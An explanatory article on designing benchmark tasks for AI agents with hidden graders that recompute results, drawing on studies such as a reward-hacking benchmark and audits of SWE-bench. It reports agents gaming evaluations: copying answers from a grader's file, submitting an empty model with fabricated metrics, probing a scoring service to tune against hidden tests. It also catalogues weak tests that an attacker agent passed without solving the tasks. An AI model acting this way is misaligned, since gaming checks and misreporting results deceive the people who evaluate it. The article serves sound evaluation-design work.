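# Designing multi-step benchmark tasks for AI agents with hidden graders that recompute results

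## What a recomputing grader is

Many benchmarks for AI agents now set long tasks, such as building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program or reconstructing a damaged dataset. An agent here is a language model that works through repeated tool calls, such as running commands and writing files. After it stops, a program called the grader scores its work. A recomputing grader derives the result again, either from the task's inputs or by running what the agent delivered, instead of relying on the agent's account of how well it did.

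In an invented example, an agent receives raw event logs from a web service, with some records labeled "faulty". It has to clean the logs, train a classifier that spots faulty records, and deliver the trained model with a short report. The report gives an F1 score of 0.91. The grader loads the model, runs it on records the agent never had, and gets 0.74.

F1 measures how well a classifier finds the members of one class. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that really are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty records that the model flags). scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function from a widely used Python library, computes it as

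F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives (faulty records that the model flags), FP the number of false positives (sound records that it flags) and FN the number of false negatives (faulty records that it misses). Suppose the unseen records include 100 faulty ones, and the model flags 100 records, 74 of them rightly. Then TP is 74, FP and FN are 26 each, and F1 is 148/200, or 0.74.

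The grade is based on 0.74. The agent may have arrived at 0.91 innocently, perhaps by testing the model on records it had also trained on, or by training twenty models and reporting the best. It may also have made the number up. The grader does not need to determine which happened, and this is much of the method's appeal, because running a model is far easier than establishing why an agent reported a particular number.

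### The parts of an evaluation

The harness is the software that starts the agent, gives it tools and records what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) divides it into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades them. A score therefore measures the model and its agent harness together, and the same model may score differently with other tools. The harness often runs the agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and processes. The trajectory is the saved record of the agent's commands, outputs and messages.

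An artefact is a file that the agent must deliver. In the example, the artefacts are the model and the report. If the task also requires the cleaned logs, and the training step depends on them, the logs are an intermediate artefact. Steps that depend on each other in this way form a chain. A self-report is any number or claim of success that the agent states about its own work. Anthropic illustrates the difference between a self-report and the actual result with a flight-booking agent, which may end its run by saying the flight is booked, though success depends on whether the reservation is in the database.

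Graders also use random seeds, schemas and checksums, which are common in software. A random seed is a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator, so the same seed always produces the same "random" logs and a new seed produces new logs of the same kind. A schema lists the fields a file must contain and the type of each. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's whole content, and even a small change to the file will usually alter it. Matching a schema is weak evidence that a result is correct, because a schema that requires a decimal number for F1 will accept 0.91 whether or not that is the true score. A matching checksum is much stronger evidence, but it helps only when exactly one file is correct, down to the byte, which can be the case for a cleaned table with a fixed column and row order but usually isn't for a trained model.

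The agent works with development cases, which are examples or tests it can see and use. Hidden cases produce the score, and the agent can neither see nor query them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, applies the same scoring formula to both, so any gap between a run's development score and its hidden score is directly visible. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment for data-science agents, the evaluator controls how the data is split into training, validation and hidden test portions, and runs exactly one evaluation on the hidden portion.

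### What a pass has to mean

A grader can pass work that does not solve the task (a false pass) or fail work that does (a false fail). Claude Opus 4.5 arguably got a false fail on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. It found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader could not credit it. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of automatic grading on 153 numerical data-analysis tasks, treats every grade as a combination of how well the agent's answer agrees with the truth and how well the grader detects that agreement. A low score alone does not show whether the agent or the grader was wrong.

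Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound evaluation. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader indicates that the task was solved. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

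The airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, failed on task validity. Some are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returned nothing therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, without knowing any of the ticketing rules. SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software projects, had trouble with outcome validity because its tests missed some edge cases, so wrong repairs could pass.

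Recomputation mainly helps with outcome validity, and how much it helps depends on the test cases. KernelBench, which asks for fast routines for graphics processors, executes the delivered code, yet Zhu and colleagues found that it overstated the rate of correct routines by 31 percentage points because its generated test inputs covered too little. Recomputation helps even less with task validity. Suppose that in the invented example a leftover column in the logs encodes the label, and the hidden records have the same column. A model that just reads that column would score close to 1.0 on the hidden records. The recomputed F1 would be accurate, but it would not show whether the agent can clean logs or train a classifier.

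### One evaluation from start to finish

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents reward hack, meaning they raise the measured score without doing the intended work. Its multi-step tasks cover data processing, log analysis, program speed and file reconstruction. Each evaluation has five stages.

1. The harness generates a task instance from a seed. This includes the input files, a private grading specification and, in the benchmark's baseline version, some decoys. In the classifier example, the harness would produce the logs at this point and set the hidden records aside.
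2. The agent works. It gets a short prompt and a specification file, and uses a command line and Python in a sandbox (a closed-off environment, such as a container) with no network access. The harness logs every command, file read and file write. A run that exceeds 15 minutes counts as a failure.
3. The harness collects the artefacts from one output folder. The grader reads submissions from nowhere else, so a good model that the agent left in another folder earns nothing.
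4. The grader, which runs outside the sandbox, recomputes the expected outputs on hidden data. The agent passes if every required artefact exists, has a readable format and matches the recomputation within a tolerance, the margin by which a result may differ and still pass. Otherwise it fails.
5. Fixed rules go through the complete log and sort the run into categories of reward hacking, such as tampering with evaluation code, copying answers from files near the task or forging an intermediate artefact. A run may fall into several categories or none.

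Thaman reports correctness and reward hacking as separate scores, because a run can be correct and still be a hack. In one task, the agent had to search a 50 MB service log for the identifiers of certain requests and write them to a file. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the task directory, found an index file that belonged to the grader, and copied the identifiers out of it in two calls. The answer was right and the grader passed it. Recomputing the result could not have caught the hack, because the file was as correct as an honest one. The hack was visible only in the log of the agent's actions. o3 was one of the more capable models tested, with the second-highest success rate of the 13 (87.9%), but it also had the second-highest rate of reward hacking (11.8%).

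Thaman checked the classification by hand. He disagreed with it on three of 50 flagged runs, all three borderline, and found no missed cases among 50 unflagged runs. This is reassuring for the known tricks, but the rules may miss new ones, so the rates are best read as lower bounds.

The log can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes one such error in the trajectories of HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. To check the final state of an airline task, the grader replayed the correct actions through the same software object that the agent had used, and this added them to the agent's own list of actions. This happened in 68% of 2,334 records. Anyone searching those records for signs of misconduct or competence would have attributed the grader's actions to the agent.

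### From held-out test sets to agents

The practice of scoring a system on data its makers did not use is about sixty years old. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces it to early work on reading handwritten characters by computer, when each laboratory evaluated its own methods. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected letters and digits from 50 people and tested other groups' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it reached only 19.6% on the new data. That data may well have been harder, and researchers still disagreed about how good the methods were, but they now had a shared dataset on which to compare them. Bledsoe then trained his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

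In the second half of the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA turned this into policy. Its earlier funding of AI had produced more promises than results, and it adopted the Common Task Framework, which required a precise task, shared data and an outside evaluator, in this case the US standards institute NIST. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that DARPA had the authority and the money to make the framework a norm. In the framework's classic form, competitors submit a prediction rule, and a referee runs it on test data that nobody else can access and announces the score. This is already recomputation, because the referee computes the score by running what the competitor submitted.

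In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) show why the referee is worth having even when everyone is honest. They trained the same small neural network 1,000 times, changing only its random starting values. All the runs fitted the training data about equally well. On a wider range of inputs, which required the network to extrapolate, the error varied from about 29 to 185 and averaged about 67. Researchers who test their own models can retrain until they get a good result and report that one.

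Public competitions added a second hidden layer. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest begun in 2006 to improve film recommendations, used one test set that contestants could access and another that Netflix kept to itself. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, has contestants submit predictions for a whole test set without labels. Its server scores two portions separately, shows only the "public" score during the contest and ranks the winners by the "private" one. Statisticians have a stricter ideal, which is to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it. Still, the looser arrangement has worked well in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle competitions and found little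 sign that contestants had tuned their entries to the public portion. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

That result doesn't automatically carry over to agents. Kaggle contestants submit a file, have no access to the machine that scores it, and get no feedback from the private portion until the contest ends. An agent works inside the benchmark's own environment, where it can run code, list directories and read any files stored next to the inputs. If it can reach the scoring service, it can also tune against it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an agent that called the service 128 times and kept the settings that scored best on the hidden test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark in which a coding agent handles 20 successive requests on the same code, prevents this by running the grader in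 a separate container and never telling the agent the verdict.

Test data can also end up in a language model's training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes treating test data as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Recomputation helps when the artefact is a program or a trained classifier, because the grader can run it on hidden cases that the language model never receives. When the artefact is a table derived from the inputs, the agent needs those inputs, so only the correct answer can stay hidden.

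Finally, the agent reports on its own work. In a task much like the invented one, Thaman recorded a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with plausible values for precision, recall and F1. The script accepted the submission, and only recomputing the metrics on the hidden data exposed it.

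## Choosing a task and writing its specification

A grader can recompute a result only if the task has a definite one. The inputs and written rules must fix the answer, so that two competent people working separately would deliver the same file, or files that differ by no more than a known tolerance. Cleaning a log by stated rules meets this condition. Training word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, meets it only loosely. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), by a reviewer of tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, describes 25 runs of such a task. The rank of "king" as the answer to "queen minus woman plus man" varied from 1 to 40 across the runs. A pass mark at rank 10 would have failed at least one sound run, and a pass mark at rank 75 would probably let poor models through.

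The author should also be able to generate fresh instances from a seed, both to replace an instance that has leaked and to test each agent on several versions of one task. A program that plants a fault in a random log may, by chance, produce a second stretch that looks just as anomalous. The instance then has two right answers, but the grader accepts only one. The written definition of an anomaly must be precise enough to decide such cases, and the generator should discard any instance for which the definition still allows more than one answer.

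Checking a result should take much less work than producing it. This is easy to arrange when the author creates the problem. For a reconstruction task, the author damages an intact dataset, and the grader compares the agent's repair with the original. For a cleaning task, the author writes the cleaning code once, and the grader reruns it on every new instance. Speed tasks take more work to check because the grader has to run and time the program.

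Finally, the task should require enough steps that an agent cannot guess the result. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by printing the entire database, because the grader only searched the reply for certain text. One of Thaman's log tasks asks for the field and value behind a fault, and for the number of records that support them. An agent might guess the field and value, but it is unlikely to guess the count. Task writers can also ask for a program that produces the answer, which Bercovich finds easier to verify than the answer alone.

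More steps do not automatically make a better task. Bercovich objects to authors who raise difficulty by adding more of the same work, since a language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds. Thaman's harder variants are made partly in this way. They have two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits, and the median number of tool calls in an honest success rises from 12 to 23. This suits Thaman's purpose of testing whether agents take shortcuts more often when the honest work is longer. An author who wants to measure skill will learn more from a step where the agent has to work out the approach.

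### Four task families

Thaman built four families of six-step tasks that make useful templates. In the table, a trace ID identifies one request as it passes through a system, and the payload is the content of that request. A shard is one of several files that together hold a dataset. Profiling a program means measuring where it spends its time. An invariant is a rule that intact data always satisfy, for example that every order belongs to an existing customer.

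| Step | Data pipeline | Log forensics | Performance optimisation | Multi-file reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean raw event logs into a table | Find the anomalous time window in a service log | Run the program to get baseline figures | Find records that an index lists but the shards lack |
| 2 | Check the table against a data contract | Extract the trace IDs that meet given constraints | Profile the program and name its slowest part | Rebuild the dataset from compressed shards |
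| 3 | Extract features | Join the trace IDs to payloads in several shards | Speed up the program without changing its results | Check the invariants |
| 4 | Train a baseline model | Derive the root cause, as a field and a value | Handle adversarial inputs | Write minimal patches for the faults |
| 5 | Evaluate the model on hidden data | Write a script that mitigates the fault | Run within a strict memory limit | Test the rebuild and patches on hidden corruptions |
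| 6 | Test the model on corrupted data | Check the script on replayed logs | Report timings, which the grader measures again | Report what changed, with figures |

Thaman describes a common order: ingest the data, validate it, transform it, produce artefacts, evaluate them on hidden data and verify that they are robust. The data pipeline follows this order exactly. The agent turns raw logs into a clean table, reports each broken rule of the contract with a count, computes features, and trains a model on them. It can check much of this work itself by counting rows or comparing a file with its schema, but the score at step 5 depends on records it has never had. Step 6 then corrupts the data, because a model can do well on hidden records that resemble the development cases and still fail when a field is missing. The corruptions can also expose a model that reads a leftover column containing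 the label, if the task's author thought to corrupt that column.

The other families follow the order more loosely. In performance optimisation, hidden tests begin at step 3, since a faster program is worthless if it gives wrong results. Reconstruction ends in a report instead of a robustness test. An author need not copy the order, but a task without the last two stages does not test whether the agent's solution works on files other than those it was given.

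### What the specification must contain

The specification file in Thaman's benchmark states the problem, the locations of the inputs, the output requirements, and the criteria for legitimate completion. Bercovich's rule is that any solution that meets the instructions should pass the tests. Terminal-Bench's call for contributions sets a stricter condition, that a solution passes if and only if it correctly completes the task.

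For the invented task of cleaning logs and training a classifier, the author would have to settle at least the following points.

| Item | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output path | Save the model as `output/model.pkl` | The grader finds no file |
| Format | Column names, types and order | The grader cannot read correct values |
| Units | Response times in milliseconds, timestamps in UTC | Values are wrong by a factor of 1,000, or by several hours |
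| Rounding | Round once, at the end, with halves going up | Python's `round` turns 2.5 into 2, while a spreadsheet gives 3 |
| Ties | Of two records with the same ID, keep the one further down the file | Two careful agents deliver different tables |
| Limits | 15 minutes, 4 GB of memory, no network | A sound method runs out of time or memory |

Such a list can grow until the task mostly tests form-filling. Bercovich calls this clerical difficulty and gives the example of an agent that fails because it put a dollar sign where the grader expected a bare number. Bercovich also wants instructions short, because every extra word may add an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss. Zhu and colleagues put more weight on stating formats in full. They cite a finding that unstated assumptions about the form of an answer led to a 5.3% underestimate of performance, and they count breaking a stated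 format as a real failure. The two positions are compatible if the author first removes requirements that nobody needs, then states every one that the grader still enforces. For example, a plain table with four columns takes less explaining than a nested structure, and the grader can ignore a trailing blank line.

The specification should also state time and memory limits. Bercovich considers it unfair to restrict resources without telling agents, since they assume normal conditions, and warns that a task running close to its limit may pass on one machine and fail on a nearly identical one. Terminal-Bench 3.0 tells agents how long they have. Repeated reminders are a bad idea, though. When Bercovich and colleagues tried a countdown, the agents began to act irrationally as the deadline approached.

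The grader must also check everything the specification asks for. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer-use tasks, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the points along the way, a driving route earns credit.

A specification should be complete without giving away the solution. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a benchmark of long programming tasks from real projects. Their engineers applied one criterion: if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the instruction must state that behaviour, but not how the reference solution implements it. One old instruction named the function and the error-handling block to change. The repaired version describes only which errors the application must raise when decryption fails. Under the same criterion, the author of a log task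 would define a duplicate record but not say how many the log contains.

Task authors find it hard to see what they have left out because they already know the answer. Bercovich describes an invoice task in which the author has planted spelling errors and written a reference solution that catches them by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. The author could just as easily have planted errors that this method would miss. An agent that uses another sensible method may then fail. One sign of this problem is a reference solution that applies the fix without first inspecting the data.

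### What an incomplete specification does to scores

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's past code changes. The agent gets the title and summary of a change and has to write the code, and a language model grades the result against the code that Meta's engineers merged. Experts reviewed 58 of the model's verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the model failed the agent on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the merged code that the agent had no way to know, such as the permitted values of a field or the priorities of items.

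The sample is small, with one expert per task, and the grader was a language model. But recomputing the results would not have helped, because a program that compared the same fields exactly would have failed the same work more consistently. The system's automatic acceptance checks compare the pass rates of stronger and weaker models, so they also don't catch an omission that lowers every model's rate similarly.

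A similar problem ended the career of a much more prominent benchmark. OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 survived. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found material faults in 59.4% of them:

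- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of implementation that a correct solution did not need. One test for the code checker pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A solution that gave the function another name failed at the import.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single fault, but its tests covered three, because the original programmers had fixed all three together.
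- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies to problems that o3 had trouble with, and the rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, the flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved from the description, an agent could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

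OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem statement, for at least some tasks. This makes incomplete specifications worse, because a model that has memorized the original code can meet unstated requirements that other models would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

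OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 faulty, and an automated pipeline flagged 200. The audit did not count a gap in a task's description as a fault if a programmer could fill it by reading nearby files. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so that they could tell such gaps from requirements that nobody could infer.

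Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. An unstated requirement was the main fault in 141 of the 731 tasks. They fixed 119 of these, mostly by adding a few words to specify an exact value, a name or an order. They discarded the other 22 because the tests depended on how the reference solution happened to be written, which no honest addition to the instruction could have fixed. In one repaired task, the agent has to list installed applications. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the original instruction reported "Sample.app". No agent had solved that version, but all five systems tested after the instruction said to leave out the ".app" ending solved the task. Some of these systems were newer models, which may explain part of the improvement elsewhere in the benchmark but hardly explains this case.

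Dan and colleagues never changed a hidden test to match an instruction, since that would alter what a published benchmark measures. Before publication, an author can still change either the test or the instruction. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests asking whether most developers who had only the prompt would write something that the tests reject. If so, the task is at fault. For benchmarks already in use, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants leaderboards to publish the hidden requirements that their tests assume. That would let readers discount a score, but agents would still have to work from the old instruction.

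### Tasks that fit badly

Some realistic tasks do not produce a file that a program can recompute. Bercovich wrote a task that has the agent install Windows XP on a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. The test searched the virtual disk for 12 Windows files and compared a live screenshot with reference pictures. This test works only while the machine is running. Harbor, a framework for running such tasks in containers, can grade in a separate container. When it does, it copies over only the files that the task declares, so running processes are lost.

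The author can often restate the deliverable as a file. Harbor's documentation shows how to collect a database dump, or a server's log of the requests it received, before the containers shut down. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also accepts disk images of virtual machines, so an author could ask for the Windows disk and have the grader boot it. However, a database dump shows only what the agent stored, not whether the service would still respond to a new request. If that matters, the grader should start the service from the delivered files and send its own requests.

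Restating also helps when a correct result can take many forms. Bercovich reviewed a Linux file-permissions task with two sets of tests. One tested whether the right people could perform the right operations, and the other inspected the permission settings directly. Different settings can have the same effect, so the second set risked failing correct work. Thaman avoids this problem in the reconstruction family by applying the agent's patches and checking the repaired data rather than the patches themselves.

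Requirements on how the agent works need similar treatment. Terminal-Bench's rubric forbids tasks from requiring a particular text editor and allows checks on process only to prevent cheating. Often the author cares about an effect of the method, which the specification can require directly. For example, it can set a memory limit that a program loading the whole file would exceed, instead of requiring the program to read its input line by line. A rule such as "do not open the customer table" can't be replaced this way, because the delivered file may look the same whether or not the agent complied. The author can check the harness's log for breaches and report them as a separate score.

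For a design document or a summary for managers, there may be nothing to run, but a language model can judge the text against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. This keeps the task realistic but makes the verdicts less certain. In tests on two further benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues found that up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. A judge from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Such a judge may be adequate for comparing agents over many tasks, but a single pass or fail from it is much less informative. Pass rates also depend on what the judge reads. One that saw only the agent's account of its work passed 90 to 96% of each model's attempts, while the judge that compared the code with the reference passed 64 to 73%.

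Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence of a model judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. Terminal-Bench's rubric is stricter and allows a model judge only in rare cases, when the task's author can show that the judge essentially never errs, for instance because several different models always reach the same verdict. Judges as unstable as those at Meta would not qualify. The stricter rule seems right for a benchmark built on recomputation. When a deliverable mixes text and numbers, the grader can recompute the numbers and leave the text unscored, as Thaman does with the final report in the reconstruction family.

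If neither restating nor judging works, the author should leave the task out. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of their 731 tasks, 33 of them because the existing tests were too weak and the engineers were not writing new tests. Terminal-Bench left out the Windows task from its first official release because the task took too long to run. Omissions like these bias a benchmark towards work that is quick and easy to check, so its authors should publish a list of the kinds of task they excluded.

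## How the grader recomputes a result

Once the specification fixes the answer, the author has to decide how the grader will reach it independently of the agent. Five methods are common. The grader can run a reference pipeline, test conditions that any correct answer meets, run the delivered program on new inputs, rerun the whole submission on a clean machine, or simulate a design. A long task often needs several methods because its steps produce different kinds of artefact.

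### Running a reference pipeline

The simplest grader contains the author's code for the step, runs it on the inputs the agent had and compares its output with the agent's. Thaman grades the cleaning of event logs this way. The grader applies the cleaning rules to the raw logs, then checks that the agent's table has the right schema, row count and checksum. The checksum would be enough for the verdict, but the row count helps explain a failure. If the table has 12 rows too many, the agent may have kept some duplicates. In the next step, the grader recomputes every rule of the data contract and checks the agent's violation counts against its own.

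This takes little extra work, since the author needs the code anyway for a reference solution. The main danger is an error in the reference, because the grader then fails every agent that does the work correctly. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem in ELT-Bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents load data from several sources into a cloud warehouse and transform it into specified tables. The researchers had an AI agent investigate 660 columns that the grader had rejected. For each column, the agent wrote database queries based on different readings of the task, looking for one that reproduced the expected values exactly. It found none for 30 columns. Human experts could not agree on what those columns should contain, so the researchers removed them from the benchmark.

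The comparison can also cover too little of the output. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) told an AI agent to pass 180 tasks without solving them. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The agent passed at least 34 of them because the original tests were too loose. One of these tasks asks for a program that merges user records from several sources. The tests compared the row count, the user IDs, the merged values of two users and one entry in a list of conflicts. The agent wrote two files by hand with those values and passed. Comparing the whole table would have taken almost no extra work.

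In 20 of the 34 tasks, the attacker succeeded only when it could read the grading code, which an ordinary agent usually can't. The figure therefore shows how many tests were weak, but little about how often agents exploit them in normal runs.

### Testing the conditions of a correct answer

A grader can sometimes check an answer without producing it. If the task is to sort a file, the grader can check that the output is in order and contains the same records as the input. Thaman's test of patches by the data they repair works this way, as does recomputing invariants such as totals and references between files.

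The checks usually take one or two passes over the data. Task authors spend their effort finding a complete set of conditions, and their typical error is to leave one out. For example, a grader that checks only whether a file is sorted will pass an empty file. One Terminal-Bench task had this fault. The agent had to recover rows of numbers from a hidden model by querying it, but the test applied a condition that also holds for an empty row. An attacker passed by saving a single empty row without querying the model. A grader for such a task should check the number and length of the rows before checking their contents.

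### Running the delivered program or model

If the artefact is a program or a trained model, the grader can run it on inputs the agent never had. In one of Thaman's log tasks, the agent must write a script that removes a fault from request payloads. The grader runs the script on held-out payloads and checks that it fixed the faulty ones and did not corrupt anything else. Without the second check, a script could pass by deleting every payload that looked suspicious.

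The amount of computation depends on how long the program runs and how many inputs the grader tries. The grader also needs a sandbox for untrusted code and must measure speed separately. Most errors come from the choice of inputs. Another Terminal-Bench task asks for one file that works as both a Python and a C program. Its tests used three fixed inputs, so a program that only looked up three stored answers passed. In a task that asks for a filter to strip scripts from web pages, the tests checked that clean pages came back unchanged, but they skipped any other page on which the filter failed to finish. The attacker's filter passed by refusing every page that contained a script, without removing any scripts.

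*MirrorCode* (2026) applies this method to rebuilding whole programs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR, which evaluates AI models. For each of 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and interpreters, the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original with any arguments and read its documentation, but can't see its source code.

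When the agent has finished, the harness copies its code to a separate sandbox that does not contain the original program, so the new program cannot call it. The harness then runs hundreds to thousands of test commands and checks that the new program's normal output and error messages are identical to the original's. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so a program that only looks up stored outputs would fail. The agent solves the task only if its program passes every test.

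Requiring identical text is fair here because the agent can run the original program and see exactly what it has to match. It would be harsh if the agent had only a written description. The method needs programs with repeatable output, so if a program prints the current time, the grader has to set the clock to a fixed time or mask the time in the output.

The requirement to pass every test is more debatable. One target, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, but its rule counts them as failures, the same as a program that prints nothing. A strict pass mark makes sense for software that has to replace the original without anyone noticing. An author who uses one should also publish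 the share of tests passed, so that readers can see how close each failed version came.

### Running the whole submission again

Some tasks ask for results, such as an experiment's tables and plots, along with the code that produced them. The grader can then discard the results and rerun the code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent had to submit a folder with all its code and a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs everything. Grading has three stages.

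1. The harness copies the folder to a new virtual machine with a standard operating system and a graphics processor.
2. It runs the script there and saves a log of the run, along with any files the script creates or changes.
3. A language model judges the submission against a rubric that one of the paper's original authors helped to write. The rubrics contain 8,316 individual requirements in total.

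To decide whether a result matches the paper, the judge looks at the script, the log and the files from the new run, so results that the agent left in the folder earlier earn no credit. A submission without the script scores zero on every requirement about running the experiments or matching their results. The new run recomputes the results, but the verdict still depends on a model judge, which achieved an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts' verdicts.

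A second run shows that the results follow from the delivered code, but not that the code would work on other data. It can also miss invented results, because a script that just prints numbers the agent typed in will print the same numbers on a clean machine. PaperBench's judge might detect this in the script, but it is not given the rest of the source code when it compares results. A grader can make such fakes easier to spot by changing, say, the random seed or part of the data before the second run and checking that the results change as they should.

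Honest work can also fail if it relies on a package or file that exists only on the machine where the agent worked. In *OWE-Bench*, packages the agent installs during development do not carry over to grading. This is a reasonable test of whether the work is complete, provided the specification describes the grading machine.

Running everything twice was inexpensive in PaperBench. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours per script, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. The judge cost more, at about $66 per submission. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the second run and has the judge assess only whether the code looks correct, which lowers the cost of grading to about $10. But for OpenAI's o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. The Code-Dev score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score, which makes it a poor substitute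 for running the code.

### Simulators and geometric comparison

When the artefact is a design, the grader can simulate how it would perform or compare its shape with a known one. One *OWE-Bench* task is to design an electric aircraft. The agent gets a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, and can make a few practice flights. The grader then simulates 34 hidden flights on three missions, varying the wind and how the aircraft is built. Only one of 112 attempts reached the top of the scoring scale.

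In another task, the agent has to develop a better procedure for sizing the parts of concrete buildings, which the grader applies to ten buildings the agent has not seen. The grader scores a design's cost only after the design passes structural checks, because a building with too little concrete to stand up would otherwise get the best score.

For tasks that reconstruct machine parts from drawings or scans, *OWE-Bench* combines a measure of geometric agreement with task-specific checks, because a model that looks right may still lack a feature. A common measure of agreement is the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a part is a 100 × 100 × 10 mm plate with a 6 mm hole drilled through it. A model without the hole would score 99.7%, but the part would be useless if a bolt had to go through it, so the grader needs to check for the hole separately.

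Simulators take the most work to build of these methods, and their errors are hard to find. An agent that searches widely for high scores may find a design that works only because the simulator gets some of the physics wrong. Similarity scores can also accept wrong outputs. In two Terminal-Bench image-rendering tasks, the test compared the agent's image with the expected one but accepted a single-pixel image. Checking the dimensions first would have prevented this.

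### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

Testing whether an answer meets the required conditions is attractive largely because it can take far less work than finding the answer. Computer scientists have developed this idea in certifying algorithms, which return their output together with a witness, extra information that proves the output correct. A separate program, the checker, takes the input, output and witness and accepts or rejects them.

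*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. Besides the divisor g, the algorithm returns two integers s and t such that g = s·a + t·b. For 252 and 198, the output is 18 and the witness is 4 and −5, since

4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18

The checker first confirms that 18 divides 252 and 198, then confirms the equation. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The checker has therefore established that 18 is the greatest common divisor without searching for it.

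*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library whose developers rewrote all their graph algorithms in this style, starting around 1995. They kept the checkers so simple that anyone could see they were correct. A wrong result could go unnoticed only if the checker also accepted an invalid witness.

A benchmark author can ask the agent for a witness, which is evidence that lets the grader check the answer. Suppose a task is to decide whether a set of database tables can be loaded in some order, given that some tables depend on others. The agent delivers a working order if the answer is yes, or a circle of tables in which each depends on the next if the answer is no. The grader can verify either one in a single pass over the dependencies. A false witness fails this check, so the agent does not have to be trusted. Requiring a witness also makes guessing useless, whereas a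 guessed yes or no would be right about half the time.

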